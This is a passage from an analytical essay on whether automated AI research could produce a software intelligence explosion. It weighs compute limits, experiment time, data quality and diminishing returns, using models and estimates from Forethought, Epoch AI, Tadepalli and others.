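In the last column, compute doesn't lower the loop's gain at any value of σ. If *m* and σ are both below one, the gain gradually falls towards *m* × *r* as labour outgrows experiments. A loop with *r* at 1.8 and *m* at 0.5 would start above unity gain and later fall below it, towards 0.9.

People who expect a bottleneck put *m* near zero. They think that only near-frontier experiments count, and that efficiency gains cancel out because they scale up the frontier run and the test run equally. Davidson replies that over the past ten years training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI chips, making near-frontier experiments scarcer, but algorithmic progress hasn't slowed. This is good evidence against an elasticity of zero, but weaker evidence about fixed hardware, because training runs were growing throughout those years and some of the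 measured software improvement may have come from that growth.

A laboratory could also hold the ability of its largest model constant for a while and use every efficiency gain to reduce the computing power that model needs. It could then run more and more tests at full size. The automated researchers would become more numerous without becoming smarter, which is enough for a runaway in simple models of the loop, though probably a less useful one than most people have in mind.

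#### Small experiments

Whether small experiments can replace large ones is partly an empirical question. Forethought's Eth and Davidson point out that OpenAI predicted certain properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute. That result is encouraging, but OpenAI was extrapolating a training recipe it had already chosen. Picking a new recipe is harder because an idea that helps a small model may not help a large one.

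*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* compares the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the older LSTM. At 10<sup>15</sup> arithmetic operations of training, the Transformer needed 6.3 times less compute for the same performance. At 3 × 10<sup>16</sup> operations, it needed 26 times less. In this case at least, a laboratory restricted to small experiments would have picked the right design, and with two sizes of experiment it would have seen the advantage growing.

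But the same result creates a different problem for a loop on fixed chips. If the advantage of a good idea grows with the size of the training run, a laboratory has to enlarge its runs to get the full benefit. Extrapolated to 10<sup>23</sup> operations, roughly the largest scale the paper considers, the total gain since the LSTM exceeds 20,000-fold, and most of it comes from two innovations, the Transformer and a better balance between model size and training data. Much of the progress that seemed to come from a steady supply of new ideas may have come from these two older ones as training runs grew, and that source of progress would end if compute were fixed.

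Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) argues that if algorithmic progress would have been half as fast with training compute held constant, then *r* is half what people have estimated. An *r* of 1.5, for example, would become 0.75. The essay accepts that this "could very plausibly block" a software intelligence explosion. Eth and Davidson had already raised the related worry that researchers may have been making the easy discoveries at each new scale of hardware, and that these would run out faster at a single scale.

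The evidence for this is thin too. The experiments behind the 20,000-fold figure stop at 10<sup>18</sup> operations, so the figure depends on a trend continuing over another five orders of magnitude. Epoch AI also notes that capabilities have recently improved without much growth in training compute, which suggests that some of the improvement came from better data. Still, this form of the compute limit is the most likely to keep the gain below one from the start, because clever experimental design can't avoid it.

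#### Better experiments

Abundant AI labour could also get more out of each experiment. Automated researchers could check code for bugs before a run begins, compare each result with everything already known, and stop a run once the answer is clear. Eth and Davidson list these and several other methods, which would help a great deal at first. If half of a laboratory's experiments are worthless, perfect selection doubles its output, but only once. A one-off improvement like this speeds up progress without changing the loop's gain. To raise the gain, researchers would have to keep finding better ways to choose experiments.

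Davidson cites a small survey that gives some evidence on how much judgement matters. Eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one instead of its median one. The median answer was six times. That is above the ceiling of five that σ = 0.7, the manufacturing estimate, implies for unlimited numbers of workers. Either that estimate is too low for AI research, or better workers can speed up progress beyond the limit that applies to adding more of them. Eight guesses can't settle which, but factory estimates describe the effect of adding workers, while an intelligence explosion would also make them better.

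A thought experiment supports the same conclusion. A company with all of OpenAI's chips, but whose staff thought ten times as slowly and were no better than OpenAI's median employee, would surely make much slower progress. If labour matters that much below today's level, it would be odd for it to stop mattering just above that level. But this is less odd than it seems, because companies hire staff and buy chips until neither is in obvious surplus, so they should already be near the point where each begins to limit the other.

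#### Stretching σ over many orders of magnitude

Davidson's doubts about the formula itself are harder to dismiss. Economists usually estimate σ from data in which the ratio of labour to capital varies by about a factor of two, but an intelligence explosion would change it by factors of thousands or millions. Nobody has tested the formula over such a range. Studies over longer periods also tend to find higher values of σ. Jones suggested that this is because firms can't use a sudden increase in labour well at first, but in time invent production methods that suit it. Davidson thinks fast AI researchers could reorganise their own work in days or weeks, so that σ would soon look close to one.

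σ could lie below the range as well as above it. Researchers find the easiest ways to save compute first, so as labour becomes more abundant, σ could just as well fall. New research methods also need testing, which uses some of the compute they are meant to save.

The companies' spending is more informative. If labour and raw compute were strong complements, the share of budgets spent on compute would have shrunk as chips got cheaper, but compute takes most of the research budget. This is hard to reconcile with a σ of 0.7 between labour and raw compute. It fits well with low substitution between labour and frontier experiments, because each experiment has become more expensive.

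Finally, Davidson replies that AI research has many routes forward and only one has to stay open. Better prompting, fine-tuning (short extra training of a finished model) and scaffolds all need little compute. This makes an early and complete halt unlikely. But these routes must also have a lot of room for improvement, and Ord's objection to a loop that only redesigns scaffolds applies to each of them.

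Davidson estimates that σ is between 0.83 and 1, and expects compute to slow progress only in the late stages. The lower end of his range doesn't quite support this. With a thousand times the labour, progress is 10 times as fast at σ = 0.83 and 32 times as fast at σ = 1, so at the lower value limited compute has already cut the speed by about two thirds. He is cautious in his own forecast, giving a 10–40% chance that effective training compute (physical compute multiplied by software efficiency) grows 100,000-fold within a year without new hardware. Eth and Davidson lower their estimate of *r* from between 1 and 4 to between 0.5 and 2 when they hold hardware fixed, and the lower range includes unity gain.

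Laboratories could narrow the uncertainty. Ho and Whitfill propose giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and measuring how many useful innovations each produces. They also propose scaling studies that test ideas from small runs in large ones, which would come close to measuring *m*. But a test at frontier scale needs a frontier training run, which few organisations can afford.

### Waiting for results

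Even a laboratory with plenty of chips has to wait for its experiments to finish. Jones's model leaves out this delay, so enough researchers can immediately raise its rate of progress to any level. Ho and Whitfill object that no number of brilliant researchers could produce unlimited progress in five minutes. Researchers have to see the result of one experiment before they can design the next.

Suppose a round of research takes five days of thinking and coding and five days of computing. Even infinitely fast researchers could only shorten it from ten days to five. Any further speedup would have to come from faster experiments. A laboratory can achieve some of this by running experiments one after another instead of side by side. If ten experiments take ten days side by side, giving all the chips to each in turn could finish one a day. The total time is the same, but each experiment can build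 on the last. This works only as far as a computation can be divided among more chips, and training divides imperfectly because it is a long series of updates, each starting from the result of the one before.

Full training runs take the longest. They took about three months in early 2025, according to Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). In that paper, Davidson responds that a laboratory can use some of its efficiency gains to train faster. If software becomes twice as efficient, the laboratory can train an equally capable model on the same chips in half the time.

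His central estimate is that, without retraining, software has to double about five times before the pace of progress doubles. To double the pace of the whole cycle, the laboratory also has to halve its training time, which takes a sixth doubling and makes acceleration take about 20% longer. The effect is the same as lowering *r*, the returns to research effort, from 1.25 to 1.2. The extra doubling cannot by itself push the loop below unity gain, because adding one to a finite number of doublings leaves it finite.

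The delay is much longer if full automation arrives while training runs are still long. Davidson also simulated a laboratory whose software improves about ten times as fast as today's when its AI takes over the research. The table gives the number of months until capability becomes infinite in his model. In reality, that point would be when progress reached some other limit.

| Doublings needed to double the pace | No retraining | First run takes 100 days | First run takes 30 days |
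|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 months | 27 months | 16 months |
| 3 | 5 months | 16 months | 10 months |
| 1.5 | 1.3 months | 4.6 months | 3.2 months |

If runs take three months, an explosion would last less than ten months only under extreme assumptions, such as those in the bottom row, which also starts with faster software progress. Gradual automation would give laboratories time to shorten their runs beforehand, so the delay from long runs is greatest, and smooths the transition most, when full automation comes as a surprise and people would be least prepared.

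Eth and Davidson conclude that training time would probably delay a software intelligence explosion rather than prevent it. In their example, a laboratory uses a 30-fold efficiency gain to cut training runs to a third of their length and give its models ten times the effective compute. They also expect competition to favour short runs, because a model that takes three months to train would be out of date by the time it was finished.

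This is convincing as long as training runs can keep getting shorter. In their argument, training time can approach zero, which is doubtful because updates must happen in sequence. A minimum cycle of, say, a week would cap the growth rate, as the fixed delay does in Burtsev's equation, but the gain could still stay above one.

### Running out of things to learn from

People have written a limited amount of good text for models to learn from. Forethought accepts in its 2026 essay on data that limits on both quantity and quality already reduce the benefits of larger pretraining runs. These limits could significantly delay the automation of AI research, which has to come before any software intelligence explosion.

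Forethought doesn't expect the quantity of data to matter much once the loop is running. Better software often needs less data and less compute to reach the same capability. Researchers can also reuse the same data across experiments, so running more experiments doesn't require more data.

Data quality is a more serious problem, because better data may be responsible for much of the software progress that forecasters extrapolate. Epoch AI doubts that better algorithms alone explain the measured gains. DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years after GPT-2. Tenfold progress a year would have made it about a million times more efficient, yet the two models have fairly similar designs. Over the same period, companies began to spend billions of dollars on data. Some of that data comes from other models. DistilBERT, a small language model that learned from the larger BERT, kept 97% of BERT's capabilities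 with 3% of the training compute.

Much of this improvement came from giving models access to quality that already existed. Companies filtered web pages, paid former investment bankers to record how they build financial models, and turned existing software into training exercises. Forethought uses the term "human-quality ceiling" for the highest quality that such methods can reach. To go beyond it, AI has to make better data than any it has seen. A model can think for a long time about a problem, write down the improved answer, and train its successor to give that answer straight away. This works, but the thinking takes compute that could have gone into experiments.

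Forethought expects this to slow the loop without stopping its acceleration. The step from human-level AI to something better gets harder, but the next step gets harder by about the same amount. If every step takes 50% longer, each can still take less time than the one before.

That conclusion depends on the handicap staying the same size. With *r* at 1.2, each doubling of software efficiency takes 89% as long as the last, so a constant handicap lengthens the whole sequence but leaves the ratio unchanged. If better data became harder to make with every doubling, and this stretched each doubling by 12% more than the one before, the acceleration would disappear because the growing handicap would lower the gain itself. Forethought gives no measurement that rules this out. It does point out that data in many areas is already close to human quality, and that if progress in those areas hasn't slowed,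 the effect is probably small.

#### Tasks with checkable answers

Models now also learn by reinforcement, in which a training program rewards them for completing tasks. This can take them beyond human examples, but it needs a reliable way to check whether they succeeded. A computer can test a proof or a program in seconds, but it may take months to find out whether a research project was worth pursuing.

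Forethought reports that the skills models learn this way have so far transferred only weakly to other kinds of work. If that continues, companies may have to build separate training tasks for most parts of AI research before AI can do all of it. Forethought expects AI to build a growing share of these tasks, since setting a hard problem and checking the answer is often easier than solving it. That is true of many puzzles and programs, but checking an idea in AI research usually takes an experiment, so a shortage of feedback on research becomes a shortage of compute and time. Whether that shortage keeps the gain below one depends on how much the laboratory can learn from small, quick runs.

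Today's models learned about the Transformer from millions of human-written papers, tutorials and code files. When AI invents a replacement, no such material will exist for it. Models still need far more examples than people do to master a new concept, so AI systems doing research could be worse at using the new method than the old one. They would first have to write a large and varied body of teaching material, and models often learn less from machine-written text than from human text. Forethought calls this slowdown a "paradigm tax". It would last until AI could learn new concepts from few examples, and then disappear. Forethought would be surprised if paradigm taxes and the human-quality ceiling together more than doubled the length of a software intelligence explosion.

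#### Feedback from the real world

An AI that is superhuman at AI research still won't know how a particular factory or tax office works. Forethought expects it to learn quickly, because the research would have produced learning methods that need as little data as people do. If 1,000 people in each occupation recorded their work for four months, the recordings would give AI about 300 years of experience in each job.

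The weak point is whether learning methods developed inside a data centre would work outside it. Forethought notes that a trained chess program can't play Go, but that one learning system, DeepMind's AlphaZero, mastered both. Both games have exact rules and a clear winner, though, so this only shows transfer between settings with perfect feedback. The Transformer is a better example because it was designed for text but turned out to work for images, sound and robot control too.

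Companies may also refuse to share data that gives them a competitive advantage. Forethought thinks exclusive contracts and competition would overcome most of this resistance, and guesses that in competitive industries AI would learn to do most work within a year of the explosion. If it took longer, the effects on the economy would be delayed, but the loop inside the laboratory could continue without the data, because it only requires AI to master the work of AI companies, which have full access to their own workplaces.

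## Do diminishing returns stop a runaway, and how soon?

Research would get harder even for a laboratory with ample chips, data and experiment time. Eth and Davidson at Forethought attribute this to some problems taking thousands of times as much work as others. Researchers solve the easy ones first, so each equal step forward takes a multiple of the effort of the last. Lambert, in Interconnects, borrows the term "complexity brake" from Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen, who argued that the better scientists understand intelligence, the harder further progress becomes.

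Harder problems don't stop a runaway if the workforce grows faster than the difficulty. Eth and Davidson imagine automated researchers who each write one paper a month, and a fixed stock of chips that can run only one of them at first. Doubling the software's efficiency takes two papers, so the first doubling takes two months, and the same chips can then run two researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two researchers need three months. If the one after that takes 18, four researchers need four and a half months. Each doubling in this example takes longer than the last because the number of papers required triples while the workforce only doubles.

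Now suppose the second doubling takes three papers and the third four and a half. The doublings then last two months, six weeks and about five weeks. Research still gets harder, but each doubling needs only 50% more papers than the last, while the workforce doubles. The returns to research effort, *r*, are about 0.6 in the first case and 1.7 in the second.

### Estimates of *r*

To estimate *r* from history, researchers divide the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. Eth and Davidson mostly rely on analyses by Epoch AI:

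| Field | Central estimate of *r* |
|---|---|
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Reinforcement learning (efficiency in using data) | 1.6 |
| Solvers for logic problems | 3.5 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 |
| Algorithms in general | about 4 |

The last row is Eth and Davidson's rough comparison. The median family of algorithms improved by 28% a year, while programming jobs and computer science degrees in the United States grew by about 7%. Image recognition, where effort is measured by the number of researchers, has the best data, but its estimates still range from 0.8 to 2.4.

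The image-recognition figure also covers only training efficiency. Fine-tuning, prompting and scaffolds add to the gains, and so do new capabilities that no efficiency measure captures. Eth and Davidson think each of these could raise *r* by up to a factor of two. This gives their best guess of 1 to 4, which they halve for fixed hardware.

Later estimates haven't narrowed the range much. Chan and colleagues cite central values of *r* between 1.2 and 1.9 for three subfields of AI. They calculate that progress would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half if *r* stayed in that range after full automation and nothing else got in the way. Those values come from Ho and Whitfill, whose *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* describes the evidence as suggestive but highly uncertain, because the data are weak and the models probably misdescribe how research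 works.

Much of the uncertainty comes from a dispute over how fast software improves. Cunningham and colleagues note that better algorithms cut the training needed to match GPT-2, a 2019 language model, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. That is about 2.5-fold a year, while Epoch AI's best guess for the whole training process is tenfold a year. The estimates differ partly because a GPT-2 test doesn't measure improvements that appear only in larger or more capable models.

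*r* rises in proportion to the growth rate of efficiency, so the dispute over that rate alone can put *r* above or below one. If research inputs, counting people and chips together, grow as fast as Ho and Whitfill estimated for OpenAI, *r* is 0.8 using the GPT-2 figure and 2 using Epoch AI's best guess. The ends of Epoch AI's range, twofold and fiftyfold, give 0.6 and 3.4. Holding the chips fixed would divide each of these values by about three. AI companies could settle much of this dispute by publishing how fast their own algorithms improve, a rate that Cunningham and colleagues list among the biggest unknowns.

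### Adjusting for a laboratory with fixed chips

The most detailed attempt to estimate *r* at the moment of full automation is Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), by Davidson and Thomas Houlden. They start from the image-recognition figure and adjust it step by step:

| Step | *r* after the step |
|---|---|
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Better training also produces more capable researchers | 2.8 |
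| Fine-tuning, scaffolds and prompting improve too | 4 |
| Computing power for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| No larger hardware offers fresh easy discoveries | 1.7 |
| Returns worsen in the years before full automation | 1.2 |

Davidson and Houlden lower the figure from 3 to 1.7 by multiplying it by 9/16, the ratio of two estimates of how long image-recognition efficiency takes to double. Epoch AI found that it doubled every nine months, while OpenAI found that it took sixteen. OpenAI held the level of performance fixed, so its estimate leaves out algorithms that help only on bigger machines. Davidson and Houlden make the adjustment because a laboratory with fixed hardware couldn't find any more of those algorithms.

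The other steps are mostly judgement, and small changes matter. Davidson and Houlden use a factor of 2 for the first adjustment, between the 1.7 that small machine-learning experiments suggest and the 2.5 that studies of human productivity suggest. Using 1.7 would give a final value of about 1.0, and using 2.5 would give about 1.5. Leaving out both upward steps would give about 0.4, which is within the range of 0.3 to 0.67 that Ho and Whitfill's spending data gave for fixed chips. So the case for a runaway depends heavily on better software making researchers smarter or faster as well as more numerous.

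Davidson and Houlden allow for this by giving the starting value of *r* a wide range, from 0.4 to 3.6, which leaves about a 60% chance that it is above one.

### Why the gain has to fall again

Software can only get so much out of a given stock of chips, just as no program could make a pocket calculator think like an expert. At that limit, more effort achieves nothing and *r* is zero, so even if *r* is above one today, it can't stay there for ever. Eth and Davidson add that *r* will have fallen less if full automation arrives sooner, so short timelines make a runaway more likely.

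Burtsev proves a version of this for his own model. Let *X* be the highest capability that the current approach to AI can reach, and let the productivity of direct research fall to zero there:

$$f(x) = \left(1-\frac{x}{X}\right)^{n}, \qquad h = \frac{n}{X-x}, \qquad R = \frac{g}{h} = \frac{g\,(X-x)}{n}.$$

Here *n* sets how steeply research productivity falls. As *x* approaches *X*, hardening *h* grows without bound. As long as the realised gain *g* stays finite, *R* must fall towards zero, so if it starts above one, it must drop below one.

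The proof does not show how soon this happens. If *g* is constant, the formula makes *R* fall linearly as capability, measured on a logarithmic scale, rises. Davidson and Houlden similarly assume that *r* falls by an equal amount with each doubling of software until it reaches zero at the limit. In both models, a gain that starts at *G* drops below one after the loop has covered 1 − 1/*G* of the logarithmic distance to the limit. The table shows how much training efficiency would improve by then if the limit were 6, 11 or 16 orders of magnitude (factors of ten) away.

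| Starting gain | Share of the distance | Limit at 10<sup>6</sup> | Limit at 10<sup>11</sup> | Limit at 10<sup>16</sup> |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 17% | 10-fold | 70-fold | 460-fold |
| 1.5 | 33% | 100-fold | 4,600-fold | 215,000-fold |
| 2.4 | 58% | 3,200-fold | 2.6 million-fold | 2 billion-fold |
| 3.6 | 72% | 22,000-fold | 88 million-fold | 360 billion-fold |

Burtsev's simulations differ in the same way. In his runs with potential gains of 3, 6 and 15, *R* falls below one at about 30%, 67% and 87% of the distance to the limit. Since he placed AGI at 50% and ASI at 80%, the first runaway ends before AGI, the second between AGI and ASI, and the third after ASI. A new architecture or training method could also raise the limit. That would increase *R* at once, so progress might come in several bursts, each ending when researchers exhaust the approach behind it.

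The limits of 6 to 16 orders of magnitude come from Davidson and Houlden. They assume that training the first fully automated researcher takes about 10<sup>28</sup> arithmetic operations, and that a person's brain performs perhaps 10<sup>24</sup> in a lifetime of learning. That leaves 4 orders of magnitude of improvement before AI learns as efficiently as people do, or 2 to 6 allowing for uncertainty.

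AI training could also become more efficient than human learning. People see little data relative to the size of their brains, spend much of their time on things unrelated to their work, and have to coordinate through speech. Together, these factors allow another 4 to 14 orders of magnitude of improvement, which Davidson and Houlden reduce to 4 to 10 in case they have counted some gains twice.

They admit that much of this is guesswork. The 700-fold improvement since GPT-2 is less than three orders of magnitude and took seven years, so even the low end of their range goes far beyond it. They are also guessing that returns fall in a straight line. Returns could collapse long before the limit if further progress needed huge experiments, or they could hold up until software was within a factor of ten of the limit.

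### How much progress fits into a year

Davidson and Houlden then simulate what happens after full automation. Their model is Jones's, with research effort made up of AI labour *L* and a fixed amount of computing power *C*, and an elasticity of substitution of one:

$$\frac{dS}{dt} = a\left(L^{\alpha}C^{1-\alpha}\right)^{\lambda}S^{1-\beta}, \qquad L \propto S.$$

*S* is the level of software, α is the weight of labour in research, and λ is below one because researchers working in parallel get in each other's way. Each doubling of software takes $2^{\beta-\lambda\alpha}$ times as long as the last. With the median values (α = 0.5, λ = 0.6, β = 0.25), *r* = λα/β = 1.2 and this factor is 0.97, so even with *r* above one, each doubling at first takes only about 3% less time than the one before.

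The initial speed-up from full automation matters more. Davidson and Houlden define full automation as replacing every researcher with 30 equally able AI systems that think 30 times as fast. Five AI researchers guessed how much this would speed up overall progress, and the average of their answers implies a tenfold speed-up for software. The model gives about fifteenfold. Earlier AI may already have made the easiest discoveries, so Davidson and Houlden use a lower median of 8, with a range from 2 to 32.

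They draw thousands of combinations from these ranges and calculate how much progress each one produces in a short period. A "year of progress" means the progress made in a year at the recent pace, half of it from growth in computing power and half from software. The simulated laboratory gets no new chips, so it needs six years' worth of software progress to match three years of overall progress. The last column below shows how much progress the initial speed-up would produce if the pace then stayed constant.

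| Progress | Period | Chance in the simulation | Chance at a constant pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | One year | 57% | 60% |
| At least 10 years | One year | 18% | 17% |
| At least 3 years | Four months | 41% | 21% |
| At least 10 years | Four months | 12% | 0% |

Davidson and Houlden put the chance of making three years of progress in one year at about 60%, and ten years of progress at about 20%. These figures would be nearly the same without feedback, because some runs accelerate and others slow down, and over a year these roughly cancel out. At a constant pace, three years of progress in one year needs an initial speed-up of at least 6, and ten years needs at least 20. The 60% is therefore mainly a judgement about how much full automation would speed up research on the first day. Feedback has a larger effect on the four-month results, where it doubles the chance of three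 years of progress and makes ten years possible.

With every input at its median, the runaway is mild. The pace starts at eight times today's, rises by less than a third, and begins to slow once training efficiency has improved about 70-fold. The laboratory makes about four years of progress in the first year and between one and two years of progress in the second.

The spread around that middle case comes from three inputs. Doubling the initial speed-up makes everything happen twice as fast. A higher *r* makes progress accelerate for longer, and a more distant limit allows more total progress. Davidson and Houlden think that exceeding ten years of progress in one probably requires a limit more than ten orders of magnitude away and an *r* that stays high until software gets close to it. Thirty years of progress in one would take efficiency gains of about 30 orders of magnitude, or a new paradigm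 that made AI far better without such gains. By contrast, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett doubt that a software intelligence explosion would last for more than one order of magnitude.

Davidson and Houlden say that nobody should trust their exact numbers. It is easier to defend the rough conclusion that a large initial speed-up could compress several years of progress into a single year even if *r* were slightly below one.

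### Naam's sceptical case

The futurist and novelist Ramez Naam doubts that the loop is close to strong enough to run away. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), he argues that on the best current data it would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself. Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, summarizes Naam's reasons: AI can automate only short pieces of the research process, each increase in capability speeds research up by less than the one before, faster progress takes exponentially more chips and money, and progress shows no sign of accelerating.

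Research takes exponentially more effort at every value of *r*, so rising effort doesn't show whether progress will run away or fizzle out. With *r* at 2, each doubling of efficiency needs 41% more effort than the last, but the automated workforce doubles in the same time, so progress speeds up. The computer chip industry needed steeply rising numbers of researchers even though Davidson has estimated that *r* for computing hardware has historically been about 7. Smith also cites the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who find that AI progress has sped up while each unit of it has required more research spending. That could happen with *r* above or below one.

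Naam's factor of 5 to 10 bears on the question more directly, but it depends on uncertain inputs. He uses a model from the Elasticity Institute, where Cunningham and colleagues work. Their own rough calibration gives a gain near 0.6, so the loop would have to become only about 1.7 times as strong to reach a gain of 1. If software improves tenfold a year, the gap disappears. Naam calls for better data and notes that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress.

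Even if Naam's figure is right for today, it describes a loop in which people still do much of the research. Full automation would strengthen the link from capability to research effort without making ideas any easier to find. A weak loop today is therefore good evidence that a runaway has not begun, but much weaker evidence about what would follow full automation. Naam's argument would hold after full automation only if *r* is below one, which the historical estimates allow but do not establish.

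There is also newer evidence against Naam's claim that progress isn't accelerating. In November 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic's benchmark scores had improved as much in one year as they would have in two at earlier rates. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. Salvaggio (2026) points out in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* that Anthropic commissioned the assessment and redacted the most useful evidence. Progress can also accelerate like this while the gain is below one, so the estimate counters Naam's claim but doesn't show that the loop can sustain itself.

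The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel disputes how soon diminishing returns will slow AI research. In a passage that Smith quotes, he compares AI research to mathematics, where AI went from failing at four-digit addition in 2023 to solving a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours in 2026. He thinks both fields reward persistence and the ability to connect ideas from neighbouring areas. If so, human researchers may have missed many discoveries that a tireless machine could easily make, and estimates of *r* based on past human research would be too low. But ideas in AI research usually have to be tested by experiment, whereas mathematics requires only a proof, so a fixed supply of chips would limit how fast AI could make those discoveries.

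### How far a fizzle can go

Capability can grow a lot even if a runaway ends quickly or never starts. Eth and Davidson give an example in which the gain never reaches one. If *r* is 0.7 and the first doubling after full automation takes a month, each later doubling takes 35% longer than the one before: 41 days, 55, 74, 100. Progress slows from the start, but after ten months software is about 30 times as good. They liken this, very roughly, to a year of recent progress from software and new chips combined, but here it would happen without new chips and would start with AI that could already do all of AI research.

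A brief period with gain above one could take AI much further. About three years separated GPT-2 from GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, and another three separated GPT-3.5 from o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in April 2025. Effective training compute has grown about tenfold a year, so each three-year gap corresponds to about a thousandfold increase, and the full six years to about a millionfold one.

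Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, estimates that a millionfold increase might allow a thousand times as many AI researchers, each considerably more capable and thinking four times as fast. In Forethought's scenario, a company would go from 30,000 expert-level systems working at 30 times human speed to 30 million superhuman ones at 120 times. If the gain then fell below one, progress would slow, but the company would keep the systems it had built.

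Some proposals would pause AI by halting the growth of computing power. If the halt began at full automation, Eth and Davidson would still expect about a year of progress at roughly today's rate, even with *r* below one.

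## Do tasks that only people can do make the transition smoother or sharper?

The simulated runaways above start on the day AI can do all of AI research. Until then, people do some of the work, and their pace limits how fast the research can go. If AI makes half of a job instant, the job goes only twice as fast, because the other half takes as long as before. The computer architect Gene Amdahl made this point about parallel computers in the 1960s. *Amdahl, Gustafson, coding agents, and you* (2026) gives the example of a job that takes one machine 100 hours, 99 of which can be split among many machines. The last hour remains however many machines are added, so the job can never run more than 100 times as fast.

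The benefit arrives very unevenly. Making the first 50 of 100 hours instant doubles the speed, and so does making one more hour instant when 98 already are. Work that only people can do could therefore hold AI research back for a long time, and research could then speed up quickly. Whether this happens depends on how fast AI takes over the last tasks and how much AI labour is available to do them.

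### Capability and efficiency

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) builds Amdahl's point into a model of the feedback loop. Jones's model treats units of research effort as interchangeable, so enough first-year computer science students would equal Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models, and enough copies of a weak AI would equal a strong one. Tadepalli finds this implausible, so he splits research into tasks and lets AI improve in two ways.

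*Capability*, written α here, is the share of research tasks that AI can do. *Efficiency* is the amount of research that a unit of computing power delivers on those tasks. If AI writes better code with the same computing power, efficiency rises. Capability rises only when AI becomes able to do a task that only people could do before.

The laboratory has a fixed number of human researchers, *L*, and a fixed stock of chips. Efficiency times chips gives *X*, the AI labour available, measured in researchers. The tasks are complements, with an elasticity of substitution σ below one. If the laboratory divides its people and chips among the tasks as well as it can, its research capacity *R* obeys two limits:

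$$R \le \frac{L}{(1-\alpha)^{1/(1-\sigma)}} \qquad\text{and}\qquad R \le L + X.$$

The first limit is the most the laboratory could achieve with unlimited AI labour while people still do the remaining tasks. At σ = 0 it becomes *L*/(1 − α), which is Amdahl's rule. The second limit is the whole workforce, human and artificial.

Progress then follows Jones's equation, with λ for the response of progress to effort and β for the growing difficulty of research. When the level of AI technology rises by 1%, AI labour rises by η% and the human-only share of tasks falls by μ%, which raises the first limit by μ/(1 − σ)%. In the long run, capacity grows only as fast as the slower of the two. Progress keeps accelerating if that growth outweighs the added difficulty, which requires both

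$$r_E = \frac{\lambda\eta}{\beta} > 1 \qquad\text{and}\qquad r_C = \frac{\lambda\mu}{(1-\sigma)\beta} > 1.$$

The efficiency returns, $r_E$, are the same as *r*. The capability returns, $r_C$, count doublings of the human ceiling rather than of efficiency. In the long run, the loop's gain approaches the smaller of the two.

If only efficiency improves, AI becomes more productive at the tasks it can already do, but the work still can't be finished until people do the rest. As a historical parallel, Jones and Tonetti (2026) estimate in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* that 87% of productivity growth in American business between 1950 and 2023 would not have happened if firms had automated no new tasks after 1950, even with machines improving as they did. The estimate is rough because they asked ChatGPT which tasks firms had automated in each year.

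If AI capability improves but efficiency doesn't, the laboratory spreads the same AI workforce over more tasks. Tadepalli compares efficiency gains to population growth for AI researchers. Without efficiency gains, the workforce stays the same size and can't keep up as problems get harder.

Neither condition requires full automation. In Tadepalli's model the human-only share keeps shrinking, say from 50% to 25% to 12.5%, but never reaches zero. At σ = 0.61, the value Tadepalli uses, each halving raises the human ceiling almost sixfold, so people always have work to do but never set a final limit. A human bottleneck rules out a lasting runaway if it stops shrinking, or shrinks too slowly to offset the growing difficulty of research. In those cases, economists who treat full automation as a condition for explosive growth are right.

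### From time horizons to a 49% result

Tadepalli estimates the efficiency returns by dividing the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research staff. For efficiency growth, he gives half the weight to the falling price of reaching a fixed score on a science test with open-weight models, after removing the effect of cheaper hardware. The other half goes to three estimates of training efficiency. Together they imply that AI becomes about 2.5 times as efficient each year. Staff at leading laboratories grew about 2.4-fold a year, so the returns are 1.07, barely above one.

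Capability is harder to measure, because nobody has published a full list of research tasks showing which ones AI can do. Tadepalli uses METR's *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person would take to do a task that an AI has a 50% chance of completing. He assumes that AI can do every task shorter than its horizon and none that are longer.

He also needs to know how research work divides between short and long tasks. He assumes a Pareto tail, in which the share of working hours in tasks longer than *T* is proportional to $T^{-k}$. METR's test tasks give a *k* of 1.31 above four hours. Since $2^{-1.31}$ is about 0.4, each doubling of the horizon shifts 60% of the work that people still do to AI.

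Horizons have doubled every 131 days since 2023, a rate of 1.93 a year in natural logarithms. Tadepalli attributes 46% of that growth to better software and the rest to more training compute, which would stop growing in a software-only loop. With staff growth at 0.86 a year, also in logarithms,

$$r_C \approx \frac{1.31 \times 0.46 \times 1.93}{(1-0.61)\times 0.86} \approx 3.5,$$

or 3.45 in his own calculation. He then drew 200,000 combinations of the inputs from the ranges he considers reasonable:

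| | Best estimate | 95% interval | Simulations above one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability returns | 3.45 | 0.60–8.22 | 85% |
| Efficiency returns | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 56% |
| Both together | – | – | 49% |

Tadepalli warns that the 49% figure depends on the ranges he chose, so it is not the probability of a runaway. In another 37% of the simulations, only efficiency fell short. Knowing the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than knowing all the other inputs together. Even if both conditions hold, a long-run gain of 1.07 is mild, because each doubling of efficiency would eventually take at most about 4% less time than the one before.

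The capability estimate is less secure than its distance from one suggests. Only 15 tasks took more than four hours and none took more than 18.5, while research projects can last months. Fitting the tail to tasks of one hour or more lowers *k* to 0.52 and the returns to about 1.4. Setting σ to zero, so that plentiful AI work can't make up for scarce human work, has nearly the same effect on the returns. Together, the two changes lower the returns to about 0.5.

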